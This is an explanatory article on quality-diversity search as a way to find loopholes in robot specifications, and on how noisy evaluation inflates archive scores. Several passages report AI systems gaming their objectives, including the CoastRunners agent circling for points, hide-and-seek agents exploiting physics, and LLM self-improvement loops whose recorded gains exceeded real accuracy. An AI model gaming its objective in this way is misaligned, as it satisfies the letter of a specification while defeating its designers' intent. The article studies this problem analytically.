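# Noise-driven novelty and descriptor gaming in quality-diversity search

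## What is quality-diversity search, and why use it to look for loopholes in a specification?

Quality-diversity (QD) search is a family of algorithms that return many solutions to a problem, all of which score well but behave differently from one another, whereas ordinary optimisation looks for the single best solution. For a six-legged walking robot, a QD algorithm returns many gaits, including slower ones that use fewer legs, which an engineer can fall back on when a leg breaks. The approach comes from evolutionary computation, in which programs improve candidate solutions by copying them with random changes and keeping the better copies. The name dates from 2015, and *Quality Diversity* (2016) set out a common framework for comparing QD algorithms.

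A user of QD search must supply two measurements, fitness and a descriptor. Fitness is a number for how well a candidate does. A descriptor is one or more numbers that summarise how the candidate behaves, such as the share of time each foot spends on the ground. The algorithm uses the descriptor to decide whether two candidates are different. It stores what it finds in an archive, often a grid in which each cell covers a range of descriptor values. Each cell keeps the solution with the highest fitness recorded there so far, called its elite. QD algorithms treat every region of the grid as equally worth filling, so the choice of descriptor largely determines what kind of variety the search produces.

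Engineers mostly want QD search for its spare solutions, but it may also be useful for testing specifications. A written specification seldom captures everything its author wanted, so a search that finds many different ways to satisfy it may find some that defeat its purpose. Machine-learning researchers call the general problem reward hacking. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) describes it as pursuing a high-scoring strategy that nobody intended, and finds no remedy yet that holds up as systems grow more capable.

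### A warehouse robot and its specification

In an invented example, a warehouse robot must touch its charging dock within 60 seconds and must never enter a red zone where people work. Whoever wrote the rules wants the robot charged, but neither rule mentions charge. A robot that touches the dock for a moment and drives away uncharged can satisfy both. This is an intent-violating strategy, meaning behaviour that satisfies the written specification but not what its author wanted.

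To search for such behaviour, a program needs a number, and a formal specification can supply one. Engineers often write requirements for moving machines in signal temporal logic, a language of formulas about quantities that vary over time. Two of its operators are enough for the warehouse. In the plain-language readings in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026), "eventually" requires a condition to hold at some moment in an interval, and "always" requires it to hold at every moment. A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, but it also has a margin, called robustness in the technical literature, that measures how far the run is from the boundary between the two. The margin is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it.

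Each of the simplest conditions has a margin, which is its signed distance from its threshold, and *Exact Smooth Reformulations for Trajectory Optimization Under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) lists the rules for combining these into an overall margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger. "Eventually" takes the largest margin over the interval, and "always" takes the smallest.

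Suppose that the dock is a round pad with a radius of 0.5 metres, that a run lasts 100 seconds, and that the robot moves at no more than 1 metre per second. Write $d(t)$ for the distance in metres from the robot to the centre of the pad at time $t$, and $r(t)$ for its distance from the edge of the red zone, with a minus sign when it is inside. The margin is then

$$\rho = \min\Big(\max_{0\le t\le 60}\,[\,0.5-d(t)\,],\ \min_{0\le t\le 100} r(t)\Big).$$

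One robot reaches the pad after 35 seconds, stays parked 0.1 metres from its centre, and never comes closer than 1 metre to the red zone. Its margin is the smaller of 0.4 and 1, which is 0.4. A second robot takes the same route and keeps just as clear of the red zone, but leaves the pad a second after arriving. It also scores 0.4. A third passes through the red zone on its way, going 0.3 metres deep, and scores −0.3. The formula has no term for charge, so refining the arithmetic cannot distinguish the first robot from the second. The margin doesn't reward speed either, so a touch at 59 seconds counts as much as a touch at 10. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes a separate measure, temporal robustness, for how much delay a run could tolerate.

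Engineers usually test a system by trying to lower its margin. In falsification, a program varies the system's input signals until it finds a run with a negative margin, which violates the specification. The experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) stopped each search at the first violation. This kind of search misses the touch-and-go robot, which passes comfortably with a margin of 0.4. A search for loopholes has to look among the runs that pass, where the margin can serve as fitness.

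### One iteration of MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites (multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites) is the most widely used QD algorithm, according to *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025). *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gave the first full description of it.

For the warehouse, let the descriptors be the distance the robot travels and the time it spends near the shelves. Ten bands of 10 metres and ten bands of 10 seconds make a grid of 100 cells. The search begins with a batch of random controllers, the programs that steer the robot. It simulates each one and keeps the best in every cell that any of them reaches. After that it repeats a short cycle:

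1. It picks one of the occupied cells at random, each with the same probability, and copies the elite there. Say the pick falls on the parked robot, which travels 35 metres, spends 4 seconds near the shelves and has a margin of 0.4.
2. It mutates the copy by making random changes to the controller. (Some versions also mix the controllers of two parents.)
3. It simulates the new robot and records its fitness and descriptor. This one crosses the pad further from the centre and then keeps driving. It has a margin of 0.25, travels 84 metres and spends 22 seconds near the shelves.
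4. It looks up the cell that matches the descriptor, here the one for 80 to 90 metres and 20 to 30 seconds.
5. If that cell is empty, the newcomer takes it. If an elite already holds it, the higher fitness wins: the newcomer would replace a robot with a margin of 0.12 and lose to one with 0.31.

This cycle's new robot is a touch-and-go robot with a worse margin than its parent, so a search that kept only the best would have discarded it. MAP-Elites can keep it without displacing its parent because it drives further.

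That separation depends entirely on the descriptors. Another touch-and-go robot might leave the pad and stop three metres away after travelling 38 metres in total. It would then fall in the same cell as the parked robot. If the two had equal margins, the new robot would not replace the elite there, because a newcomer has to score higher, and the search would discard the loophole it had found.

Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons why some cells stay empty. Either no candidate can produce that descriptor, or one can but the search has not found it. In the first case, for instance, the shelves might stand 15 metres from the start, so no robot could drive less than 10 metres and still spend 50 seconds beside them. An occupied cell does not necessarily contain a successful robot, because the best one found there may have a negative margin.

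To grade a whole archive with one number, researchers add up the fitness of its elites:

$$\text{QD-score}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}Q_i,$$

where $t$ is the number of cells and $Q_i$ is the highest fitness recorded in cell $i$, or 0 if the cell is empty. *Quality Diversity* applied this to simulated robots in mazes, with 1,024 cells worth up to 1,000 points each. On the easiest maze most of the 20 MAP-Elites runs scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell and still scored only 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, because many of their cells held robots that mostly drove around inside a dead end. A count of filled cells would have rated those three runs as perfect.

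Because margins can be negative, this sum can penalize finding a robot for a previously empty cell. A robot with a margin of −0.3, for example, lowers the QD-score by 0.3. Adding a constant to every margin, large enough to make them all positive, prevents this.

### Novelty search

An older method related to MAP-Elites uses no fitness score at all. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that a score can mislead a search, because the steps that lead to a goal may not look like progress towards it. They give the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling doesn't work and escaping requires first pushing the fingers together, which seems to make matters worse.

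Novelty search therefore rewards a candidate only for behaving unlike earlier ones. It measures this by sparseness, the mean distance from a candidate $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours in the space of descriptors:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour and dist is whatever measure of difference suits the task. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. With $k=3$ and neighbours at distances 2, 3 and 7, the sparseness is 4. A candidate above a set threshold enters the archive permanently, so the next one to behave the same way earns less.

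If a two-legged robot has only ever fallen over, novelty search rewards it for falling in a new way. Once the search has run out of new ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do something different, and walking can emerge even though the reward doesn't measure it. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer evaluations than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal.

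Novelty search puts no pressure on candidates to perform well. The earliest QD algorithm, novelty search with local competition, restored that pressure by comparing each candidate's fitness only with that of its neighbours. MAP-Elites gets a similar effect from its grid, but it has no built-in preference for rare behaviour. It picks parents uniformly, and variety accumulates because cells never empty once they are filled.

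### One loophole or many

An optimiser with a single objective concentrates on whatever scores best, so it tends to find one loophole and keep exploiting it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, retells the well-known case of a program that was learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players without having to finish the course, and nothing in its training favoured looking for other strategies.

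After a search finds one loophole, someone has to close it and run the search again to find the next. This happened with simulated players of hide-and-seek, another case in the collection. The hiders first learned to grab a wall and carry it off across an endless plain, so the researchers enclosed the space. Later training produced seekers that surfed on boxes and hiders that pushed ramps out through the new walls. Repeating the search from new random starts is not a reliable substitute for this patching. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues showed that a commercial ice-hockey game contained at least ten ways of scoring, although 20 ordinary training runs found only two.

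A strategy in an archive competes only with others in its own cell, so the search can turn up behaviour nobody thought to look for. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a team that ran MAP-Elites on a simulated six-legged robot, using the time each foot spent on the ground as the descriptor. The search filled the cell for walking without any foot touching the ground during the entire run, which the team had thought impossible. The video showed that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows. Dharna and colleagues report a similar result with a simulated humanoid. After its designers removed the rule that ended a run when the torso dropped too low, it slid along on its hips with almost no foot contact.

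Searching for all the cells' elites together can also improve the results, because a mutated copy of one cell's elite can turn out to be the best robot yet for a distant cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches that each aimed at one cell.

However, variety helps only if it leads towards behaviour that satisfies the specification, and maze experiments show that it may not. *Quality Diversity* compared searches that described a robot's behaviour by where it ended up with searches that used the compass direction it mostly faced during each fifth of the run. On the two hard mazes, every search that used the end position made more progress than a plain search for fitness, while every search that used direction alone made less, since a robot can face every combination of directions without making progress through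 the maze.

The warehouse descriptors look more like direction than end position. A robot can produce most values of distance and shelf time without going near the dock. An archive built on these descriptors might hold several distinct ways to meet the two rules and stay uncharged, or the same one forty times.

### Four ways the archive can mislead

A filled cell with a good margin is therefore only a candidate. We still need to check whether the robot does the same thing when the simulation runs again, and whether its difference from its neighbours means anything. One noisy evaluation can overstate a robot's margin, producing what Flageat and colleagues call a "lucky" solution, which holds a cell that a better robot should have. In noise-driven novelty, a robot that wanders at random gets a different descriptor on each run, so its near-copies scatter across the grid and look varied only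 by chance. Robots that touch the dock, leave, and loiter by the shelves for 30 seconds or for 50 may do so reliably on every run, yet fill whole regions of the grid with differences that have no bearing on charging. And if the simulator measures distance by counting wheel turns, a robot can spin its wheels against a wall and take the cell for a long journey without making one, which is descriptor gaming.

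## How does noisy scoring make mediocre solutions look like the best?

The same warehouse robot can get different margins on different runs. Its wheels may slip, it may start a few centimetres to one side, or the tracking camera may measure its position inaccurately. But MAP-Elites evaluates each candidate only once and keeps that result for as long as the candidate holds its cell. Newer systems still use this rule, including *AgenticEvolve* (2026), in which language-model agents write and revise programs.

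A search that keeps the highest score in each cell tends to keep the scores that errors have pushed up. The errors therefore don't cancel out, so even occasional wrong scores matter.

### A distribution in place of a number

Researchers call the noisy version of the problem uncertain quality-diversity. Each solution has a distribution of possible fitness values and another of possible descriptors, and one evaluation draws a single value from each. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, took the goal to be the largest possible sum of expected fitness over all the cells. Flageat, Grillotti and Cully (2023), in *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains*, state it with a condition on the descriptors:

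$$\max_{\mathcal A}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal A}\mathbb E[\tilde f_i]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb E[\tilde d_i]\in\text{cell}_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the archive, $\tilde f_i$ and $\tilde d_i$ are the noisy fitness and descriptor of solution $i$, and $\mathbb E$ is the average over infinitely many evaluations. A robot that travels 84 metres on average belongs in the cell for 80 to 90 metres, even if one run in ten reaches 91. It contributes its average margin to the total, regardless of its best run.

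In each cell, MAP-Elites keeps the highest single score measured for any candidate that has landed there, so the search maximises the sum of these scores rather than the sum of the solutions' expected scores. The two sums are the same without noise, but with noise a solution can raise the recorded total without raising the expected total.

A good expected margin doesn't make a robot safe. If a robot's margin averages 0.1 metres with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and the variation comes from its driving and not from the camera, it breaks a rule on about 31 per cent of its runs. The expected margin is therefore an incomplete goal, and MAP-Elites doesn't measure even that.

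### The best of a hundred readings

One of the warehouse robots cuts 0.3 metres into the red zone, so its true margin is −0.3 metres. Suppose that the tracking camera adds an error to each reading of the margin, and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. The robot appears to satisfy the specification only if the error exceeds 0.3 metres, or 1.5 standard deviations. The probability of that is

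$$P(Z>1.5)\approx 0.067,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A single evaluation gives the right verdict about 93 per cent of the time.

But the search may produce many robots that drive almost the same route. If it evaluates 100 equivalent copies, the chance that none of them appears to pass is $0.933^{100}$, or about one in a thousand. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the expected best reading is

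$$-0.3+0.2\times 2.51\approx +0.20\ \text{metres}.$$

If all the copies fall in one cell, that cell's elite will typically be recorded as staying 20 centimetres outside the zone, even though it drives 30 centimetres into the zone on every run.

| Equivalent copies evaluated | Chance that at least one appears to pass | Expected best reading (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | −0.30 |
| 10 | 50% | +0.01 |
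| 100 | 99.9% | +0.20 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | +0.35 |

This elite drives through an area where people work. The rules forbid that, but a measurement error gave it a passing score. An engineer looking for loopholes could easily mistake it for a robot exploiting badly written rules, which might behave the same way and also pass.

Each reading in this example is unbiased, since the camera errs upwards as often as downwards, but selecting the maximum introduces a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the same effect in business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. In their illustration, quoted in the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85,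 so the analyst overestimates the chosen option by that amount on average.

The arithmetic assumes that the errors are independent. If a badly mounted camera shifted every reading by the same amount, the probability of a false pass would be 6.7 per cent for 100 copies, the same as for one. Errors are often partly shared. If half the variance of the error were common to all 100 readings, selection could act only on the other half, and the expected best reading would fall from +0.20 to about +0.05 metres.

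The copies were also equally bad, which is the worst case. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula that allows for real differences between candidates. With independent errors it simplifies to

$$\text{expected overstatement}=\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\;\kappa_K,$$

where $e$ is the standard deviation of the errors, $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values, and $\kappa_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ standard normal draws. It is about 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. When $s$ is zero, the formula gives $0.2\times 2.51$, which is the half-metre gap between −0.3 and +0.20.

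Now suppose that the 100 robots differ, with true margins that average −0.3 metres and have a standard deviation of 0.2, the same as the noise. The best reading now averages about +0.41 metres, while the true margin of the robot that produced it averages about +0.05. That robot is much better than the average one, but its reading overstates its margin by about 0.35 metres. If the camera were more accurate, with errors that had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, the overstatement would shrink to about 5 millimetres. Noise therefore does most harm when it is large compared with the real differences among the candidates.

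Hu and Tang measured the effect in systems that keep a single incumbent instead of an archive. Each loop had a language model rewrite its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better than the current version on a small set of test questions. When the set had 16 questions, the final recorded accuracy exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. When the task was sorting bank customers' queries, loops with 16 questions recorded an average improvement of 12.5 points, but real accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The candidates in each round shared roughly half of the variance in their errors, because the loop compared them all with the same incumbent on the same questions.

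### Why a lucky record lasts

Once the red-zone robot has a recorded margin of +0.20 metres, a new candidate in the same cell has to score higher than that to replace it. Suppose the next candidate is a touch-and-go robot with a true margin of +0.1 metres. It is a real loophole and a much better robot by the specification, but its single reading exceeds +0.20 only if its error is more than half a standard deviation above zero, which happens about 31 per cent of the time. The other 69 per cent of the time, MAP-Elites discards the loophole and keeps a robot that doesn't satisfy the rules.

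Even when the better robot gets in, its score is inflated. The readings that beat +0.20 average about +0.33 metres, so a third robot then has to beat a higher score. Flageat and colleagues describe how only luckier and luckier solutions can displace the outliers, until the recorded fitness values become unrealistic. A better candidate can still win on merit if its advantage is large compared with the noise, but among candidates of similar quality, a higher record always means a luckier reading.

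The effect can easily look like progress. Among equivalent copies with independent errors, the $n$-th reading is the highest so far with probability $1/n$. Over 100 copies, the record therefore rises about four times after the first reading, although no robot is better than another. The insertion rule also prevents the record from falling. *GAE* (2026), which describes another system for evolving programs, notes that admitting only strict improvements guarantees a QD-score that never decreases. This guarantee applies to the recorded scores, even if the true ones fall.

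Overvaluing a solution can also stall a search that keeps only one. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) explains that an algorithm with an overvalued parent may get stuck for a long time because all the parent's offspring appear worse.

How long it stays stuck depends on whether a real solution can reach the inflated score. Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, prove that on one classic problem it soon can. Their algorithm stores a string of $n$ zeros and ones, mutates it, and keeps the result if it scores at least as well. The score is the number of ones before the first zero. Noise sometimes flips a random bit just before scoring, which can raise a string's score above its true value, and the algorithm never rescores the stored string. Yet in their simplest case,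 with noise on half of all evaluations, it needs at most about $6n^2$ steps on average to reach the all-ones string and score it correctly. Without noise, the time also grows with $n^2$. If the algorithm instead rescores the stored string at every comparison, even rare noise can make the search impractically slow on long strings.

The proof relies on the fact that, in that problem, a single mutation can make an overstated score true by flipping the same bit that the noise flipped. The warehouse has no such property. The dock term in the specification can't exceed 0.5 metres, the value at the exact centre of the pad, so no robot has a true margin above that. But a parked robot with a true margin of 0.4 has about a one in six chance of a reading above 0.6. After that, only a robot whose score is also overstated can replace it in its cell.

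### Illusory and corrected archives

To find out how much of a finished archive is due to luck, researchers evaluate every solution in it many more times. They then insert the solutions into an empty grid using the new estimates of fitness and descriptor, keeping only the best solution in each cell. They call the original the illusory archive and the rebuilt one the corrected archive. The corrected archive can have empty cells where the illusory one had solutions.

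An example with three warehouse robots shows the procedure. All three spend less than 10 seconds near the shelves, so only the distance band matters.

| Robot | Recorded distance | Recorded margin | True distance | True margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–40 m | 0.35 | 30–40 m | 0.10 |
| B | 40–50 m | 0.30 | 30–40 m | 0.20 |
| C | 80–90 m | 0.25 | 80–90 m | −0.30 |

Adding 1 to every margin keeps the terms positive and gives a recorded QD-score of $1.35+1.30+1.25=3.90$. After re-evaluation, robot B moves into A's cell and replaces it because B's true margin is higher. Robot C stays in its cell with a failing margin. Two cells remain occupied, and the corrected QD-score is $1.20+0.70=1.90$.

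The difference between the two scores is the QD-score loss, here 2.00, or 51 per cent of the recorded score. Overstated margins account for 0.90 of it. The other 1.10 is robot A's true contribution, which disappears because A and B are the same kind of robot. A large loss can therefore come from inflated fitness, misplaced descriptors or both, and the cause can't be identified from the total alone.

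A low loss doesn't make an archive good, either. An algorithm that found only three terrible robots but recorded their true margins would have zero loss. Researchers therefore also compare corrected QD-scores, which measure what the search found once the effect of lucky evaluations is removed.

The corrected archive is itself an estimate. When the true values are unavailable, Flageat and colleagues approximate them with the median of 512 new evaluations. The median and the average agree closely for symmetric noise like the camera's, but they can differ for a robot whose behaviour varies. If a robot scores 0.4 on 60 per cent of runs and −1 on the rest, its median margin is 0.4 and its average is −0.16. That robot would count as a success in a corrected archive based on medians, but not under the formal goal, which uses the average.

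### How far recorded scores have misled

In 2019, Justesen and colleagues plotted recorded and corrected archives side by side. One of their tests used the Rastrigin function, a standard optimisation problem with many local peaks, and added noise to both the fitness and the descriptors. As the ordinary versions of MAP-Elites ran longer, their corrected archives lost filled cells and total quality because unstable solutions kept entering. This happened even when each recorded score was an average of several evaluations. The recorded total would not have revealed the decline, which took many extra evaluations to detect. They ran each version of this test only three times, and report the decline for noise on both fitness and descriptors, not for noise on fitness alone.

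In a larger experiment, *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (Flageat and Cully, 2020) added normally distributed noise to both measurements in three tasks: the Rastrigin function, a simulated arm with eight joints and a simulated six-legged robot. With standard MAP-Elites, fewer than 20 per cent of the elites belonged in the cells that held them. The grids had about 10,000 cells, and smaller cells make misplacement easier. The first two tasks also ran for 20 million evaluations each, an average of about 2,000 per cell, so there were far more chances for error than with the 100 copies in the warehouse.

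In 2023 Flageat and Cully compared MAP-Elites with newer algorithms under the same limit on evaluations per generation, and again found it limited when evaluations are uncertain. With enough noise, its archive might even have a lower QD-score than one from random generation, which draws every candidate afresh instead of mutating stored ones. This could happen even if the random controllers walked no better, because QD-score depends on the number of filled cells as well as on fitness. An archive of poor walkers that stay in their cells can outscore one of better walkers that crowd into fewer cells when measured accurately.

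Mutation makes lucky scores more likely, because a mutated copy usually has nearly the same true fitness as its parent and often lands in the same cell. Evaluating thousands of such children amounts to scoring a few similar controllers repeatedly, as with the 100 copies of the red-zone robot. A lucky elite is as likely to become a parent as any other elite. Its mediocre descendants keep landing in its cell and nearby ones, and each could score even higher by luck.

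Hu and Tang's formula supports the same conclusion. Close relatives differ little in true quality, so errors decide most contests between them. Controllers drawn at random usually differ much more, so true quality accounts for a larger share of the differences in their scores. Random generation also doesn't return to successful regions, where repeated sampling would give errors more chances to inflate a score. MAP-Elites does return to them, which makes it effective when scores are reliable, since small changes to a good solution are a sensible way to find a better one.

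Flageat, Grillotti and Cully separated noise in the fitness from noise in the descriptor using a simulated arm whose descriptor is the position of its hand. In one version of the task, only the fitness is noisy, so every solution stays in its proper cell and any loss comes from inflated scores. MAP-Elites did worse there than a variant that averaged 30 evaluations of each candidate, so inflated scores hurt performance even when the descriptors are accurate. The researchers also note that the amount of noise matters. A small error in the descriptor may have almost no effect, because most re-evaluations land in the same cell, while very large errors in fitness can make comparisons nearly meaningless.

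The finding about plain MAP-Elites held up in 2025, when Flageat and colleagues compared it with newer methods that evaluate solutions repeatedly or store several in each cell. They used the arm, the six-legged robot, a two-legged robot called Walker and a four-legged one called Ant, with ten runs per task and 1,024 evaluations per generation. Plain MAP-Elites was among the worst on corrected QD-score in every task, including the version of the arm task with noise only on fitness. They did not test random generation, so their results don't show whether noise can make plain MAP-Elites do worse than an unguided search.

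## Why does the search favour behaviour that is merely random?

A lucky fitness reading helps a robot in one cell. A descriptor that changes from run to run can have a larger effect, because it scatters near-copies of the same robot over many cells. Suppose a touch-and-go robot drives around at random after leaving the dock, always keeping clear of the red zone. Its margin is 0.4 on every run, so its fitness does not depend on luck. The distance it travels averages 66 metres, with a standard deviation of 8 metres.

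Suppose also that no robot has yet driven more than 90 metres, so the top distance band is empty. For the wandering robot, 90 metres is three standard deviations above average. If its distances follow a normal distribution, a single run gets that far with a probability of 0.135 per cent. But the search also produces mutated copies, many of which wander in the same way. If each copy reaches the band with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ copies does so is

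$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which for 1,000 copies is $1-0.99865^{1000}\approx 0.74$. A robot with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 metre would have to be 24 standard deviations above average, so in practice it never gets there.

| Near-copies evaluated | Chance that at least one passes 90 metres | Average number of distance bands reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 3.4 |
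| 100 | 13% | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 6.2 |

One success is enough to earn a robot its place in a cell, because the search never checks whether the robot can return there. A later robot might drive 95 metres on every run, but it can't replace the wanderer if its margin is also 0.4.

Wanderers that occupy several cells also have more offspring, because MAP-Elites picks parents uniformly from the occupied cells. A family of wanderers with five cells gets five times as many children as a steady robot with one, and most of those children wander too. If a better robot takes one of the family's cells, the family keeps the others. Wanderers are most secure in cells that few other robots reach, because in crowded cells a robot with a higher margin soon replaces them.

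All these near-copies average about 66 metres, so after enough fresh evaluations they would all move to the band for 60 to 70 metres, and only one would keep a place. Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues (2024) describe this collapse of an archive into a few solutions with similar descriptors in *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity*. The loophole in this example is real, since the robot leaves the dock uncharged every time, but the archive contains five entries for what is only one loophole.

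### Randomness in the world, the controller and the measurement

A robot's descriptor can vary because the world varies, because the controller makes random choices, or because the measurement is inaccurate. The effect on the search depends on whether some robots' descriptors vary more than others'.

Measurement error often affects every robot equally. A faulty distance counter that adds the same spread of errors to all readings puts robots in the wrong cells, but it gives an erratic driver no advantage over a careful one. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) add noise with the same spread to every solution's results for their simulated arm and six-legged robot.

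Variation in the world usually affects some controllers more than others. Flageat and Cully give the example of a legged robot whose joints start in slightly different positions on each run. If one leg starts too high, a controller that hops on that leg is more likely to fall than one that uses both legs equally. Neither controller contains any randomness, but the hopping controller's descriptor varies more.

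A controller can also be random itself, for instance if it chooses each turn with a random number generator. It would then wander even in a perfectly repeatable world. To separate these sources of randomness, an engineer can first measure the same recorded run again, which isolates measurement error. The engineer can then replay the simulation with the same starting position and disturbances, which isolates the controller's own randomness.

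### What happened to an archive of drone swarms

*A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (Engebraaten, Moen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which only the descriptors were noisy. The researchers used MAP-Elites to evolve controllers for a simulated swarm of drones that had to explore an area, maintain a communication network and locate a radio transmitter, all at the same time. Artificial forces steered each drone towards or away from eight things, including its six nearest neighbours and the least visited square nearby. The controller had 32 adjustable numbers, and each mutation changed one.

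Each job supplied a descriptor. The exploration descriptor was the median number of visits to each square of the area, which replaced an average that swarms had gamed. The communication descriptor was the area covered by the largest connected group of drones, and the location descriptor was the variance of the swarm's estimates of the transmitter's position. The grid had 10 bins for exploration, 100 for communication and 10 for location, which made 10,000 cells.

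The researchers calculated fitness directly from the controller's numbers, without running a simulation:

$$f=\frac{1}{\lVert t\rVert+\lVert k\rVert},$$

where $t$ and $k$ are the lists of numbers that set the strength of the forces. Weaker forces gave higher fitness, because gentle movement saves battery power. A controller always had the same fitness, so no elite could owe its place to an inflated score.

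They evolved archives with 1, 5 or 10 evaluations of each controller, averaging the descriptors when there was more than one evaluation. They tested 40,000 controllers in each search. They then corrected each finished archive with up to 100 fresh evaluations of every controller.

| Evaluations per controller during the search | Entries recorded | Left after 20 re-evaluations | Left after 50 | Left after 100 | Share left after 100 |
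|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,937 | 823 | 744 | 700 | 23.8% |
| 5 | 1,957 | 857 | 759 | 724 | 37.0% |
| 10 | 1,841 | 859 | 800 | 743 | 40.4% |

The archive built from single evaluations lost more than three-quarters of its entries because their averages fell in the same cells. Engebraaten and colleagues suggest that many entries were duplicates.

The experiment measures how much of the recorded variety disappears under more accurate measurement, so it does not show that 76 per cent of the controllers were useless. Two good controllers may average out to the same cell, in which case re-evaluation discards one of them. A poor controller survives if nothing better shares its cell. To find out how many controllers could do a particular job, an engineer would have to test them on that job.

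The search with ten evaluations per controller needed ten times as many simulations as the search with one. The table shows that it recorded 1,096 fewer entries but had only 43 more after 100 re-evaluations. The extra evaluations mostly made the record more accurate, and the search found few additional kinds of behaviour. The difference of 43 may even be due to chance, since eight separate searches with five evaluations per controller recorded an average of 2,031 entries, with a standard deviation of about 101.

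The researchers also ran one controller 1,000 times and found that each of its descriptors varied enough to move it between bins. When they plotted the typical spread of selected controllers, those at the edge of the archive often had archived positions at the edge of their own spread. They therefore suggested that MAP-Elites might be biased towards high-variance controllers, which sometimes fill a hard-to-reach cell by luck.

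The plot does not establish that the search favours erratic controllers. If every controller varied by the same amount, the outermost cells would still go mostly to controllers on unusually extreme runs, because the search keeps extreme results. Many entries would also merge after re-evaluation, especially with 100 narrow bins for communication. To show a bias, researchers would have to compare the variance of the controllers the search kept with the variance of those it could have kept.

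### Does MAP-Elites really prefer erratic robots?

In 2023 Flageat and Cully introduced a measure that bears on the suggestion. They evaluated each solution in a finished archive 512 times and calculated the variance of its descriptor, $v_i$. They divided this by the largest variance observed in the same cell, $v_i^{\max}$, because some kinds of behaviour are harder to repeat than others. The Reproducibility-Score adds up the results over the archive:

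$$R=\sum_i\left(1-\frac{v_i}{v_i^{\max}}\right).$$

Flageat and Cully reported this bias for the Walker and Ant robots, whose starting positions and speeds varied between runs. MAP-Elites and random generation had the lowest scores among the methods they compared. On Walker, random generation scored higher than MAP-Elites. They interpret this as a sign that breeding from stored robots multiplies the erratic ones, which would explain the result. They also say the swarm study highlighted the bias, although that study only suggested it.

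In Ant, by contrast, random generation scored lower than MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully's explanation is that some of Ant's cells are hard to reach, so robots with variable behaviour are the most likely to land in them. Random generation then does little to improve on the first robots to arrive, whereas MAP-Elites keeps producing modified robots, some of which may be good enough to replace the erratic ones. If this is right, erratic robots can fill an archive without any breeding, and breeding can spread them or help to remove them.

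The score is a sum over the robots in an archive, which weakens it as evidence for either account. An archive of 100 perfectly repeatable robots scores 100, and so does one of 500 robots whose variance is 80 per cent of the maximum for their cells. On Walker, random generation also had a higher corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites, so its advantage may come partly from keeping more robots. Flageat and Cully make a similar point about a version of MAP-Elites that averages several evaluations. It scored about the same as the plain version, probably because it found steadier robots but fewer of them.

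An average for each robot avoids this problem. In *The Quality-Diversity Transformer*, Macé, Pierrot and colleagues (2023) measured spread, the mean distance between the descriptors that one controller produces on different runs. Their version of Ant had to reach points on a plane 30 units wide, and the robot was about 2 units across. They chose targets all over the plane and ran the archive's nearest robot ten times for each. With MAP-Elites, the average spread was 3.76 units, nearly twice the robot's width. The controllers and the physics were deterministic, so all the variation came from small differences in the starting position.

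The same researchers tried a version of MAP-Elites that accepts a new solution into an occupied cell only if it has higher fitness and lower spread. This version reduced the average spread to 2.33 units, so steadier controllers existed and plain MAP-Elites had not kept them. Averaging several evaluations without selecting for low spread gave 4.50 units, worse than plain MAP-Elites. On a two-legged running robot, averaging gave slightly less spread than MAP-Elites, but still much more than direct selection. An accurate average puts an erratic robot in a more suitable cell but doesn't make its behaviour steadier.

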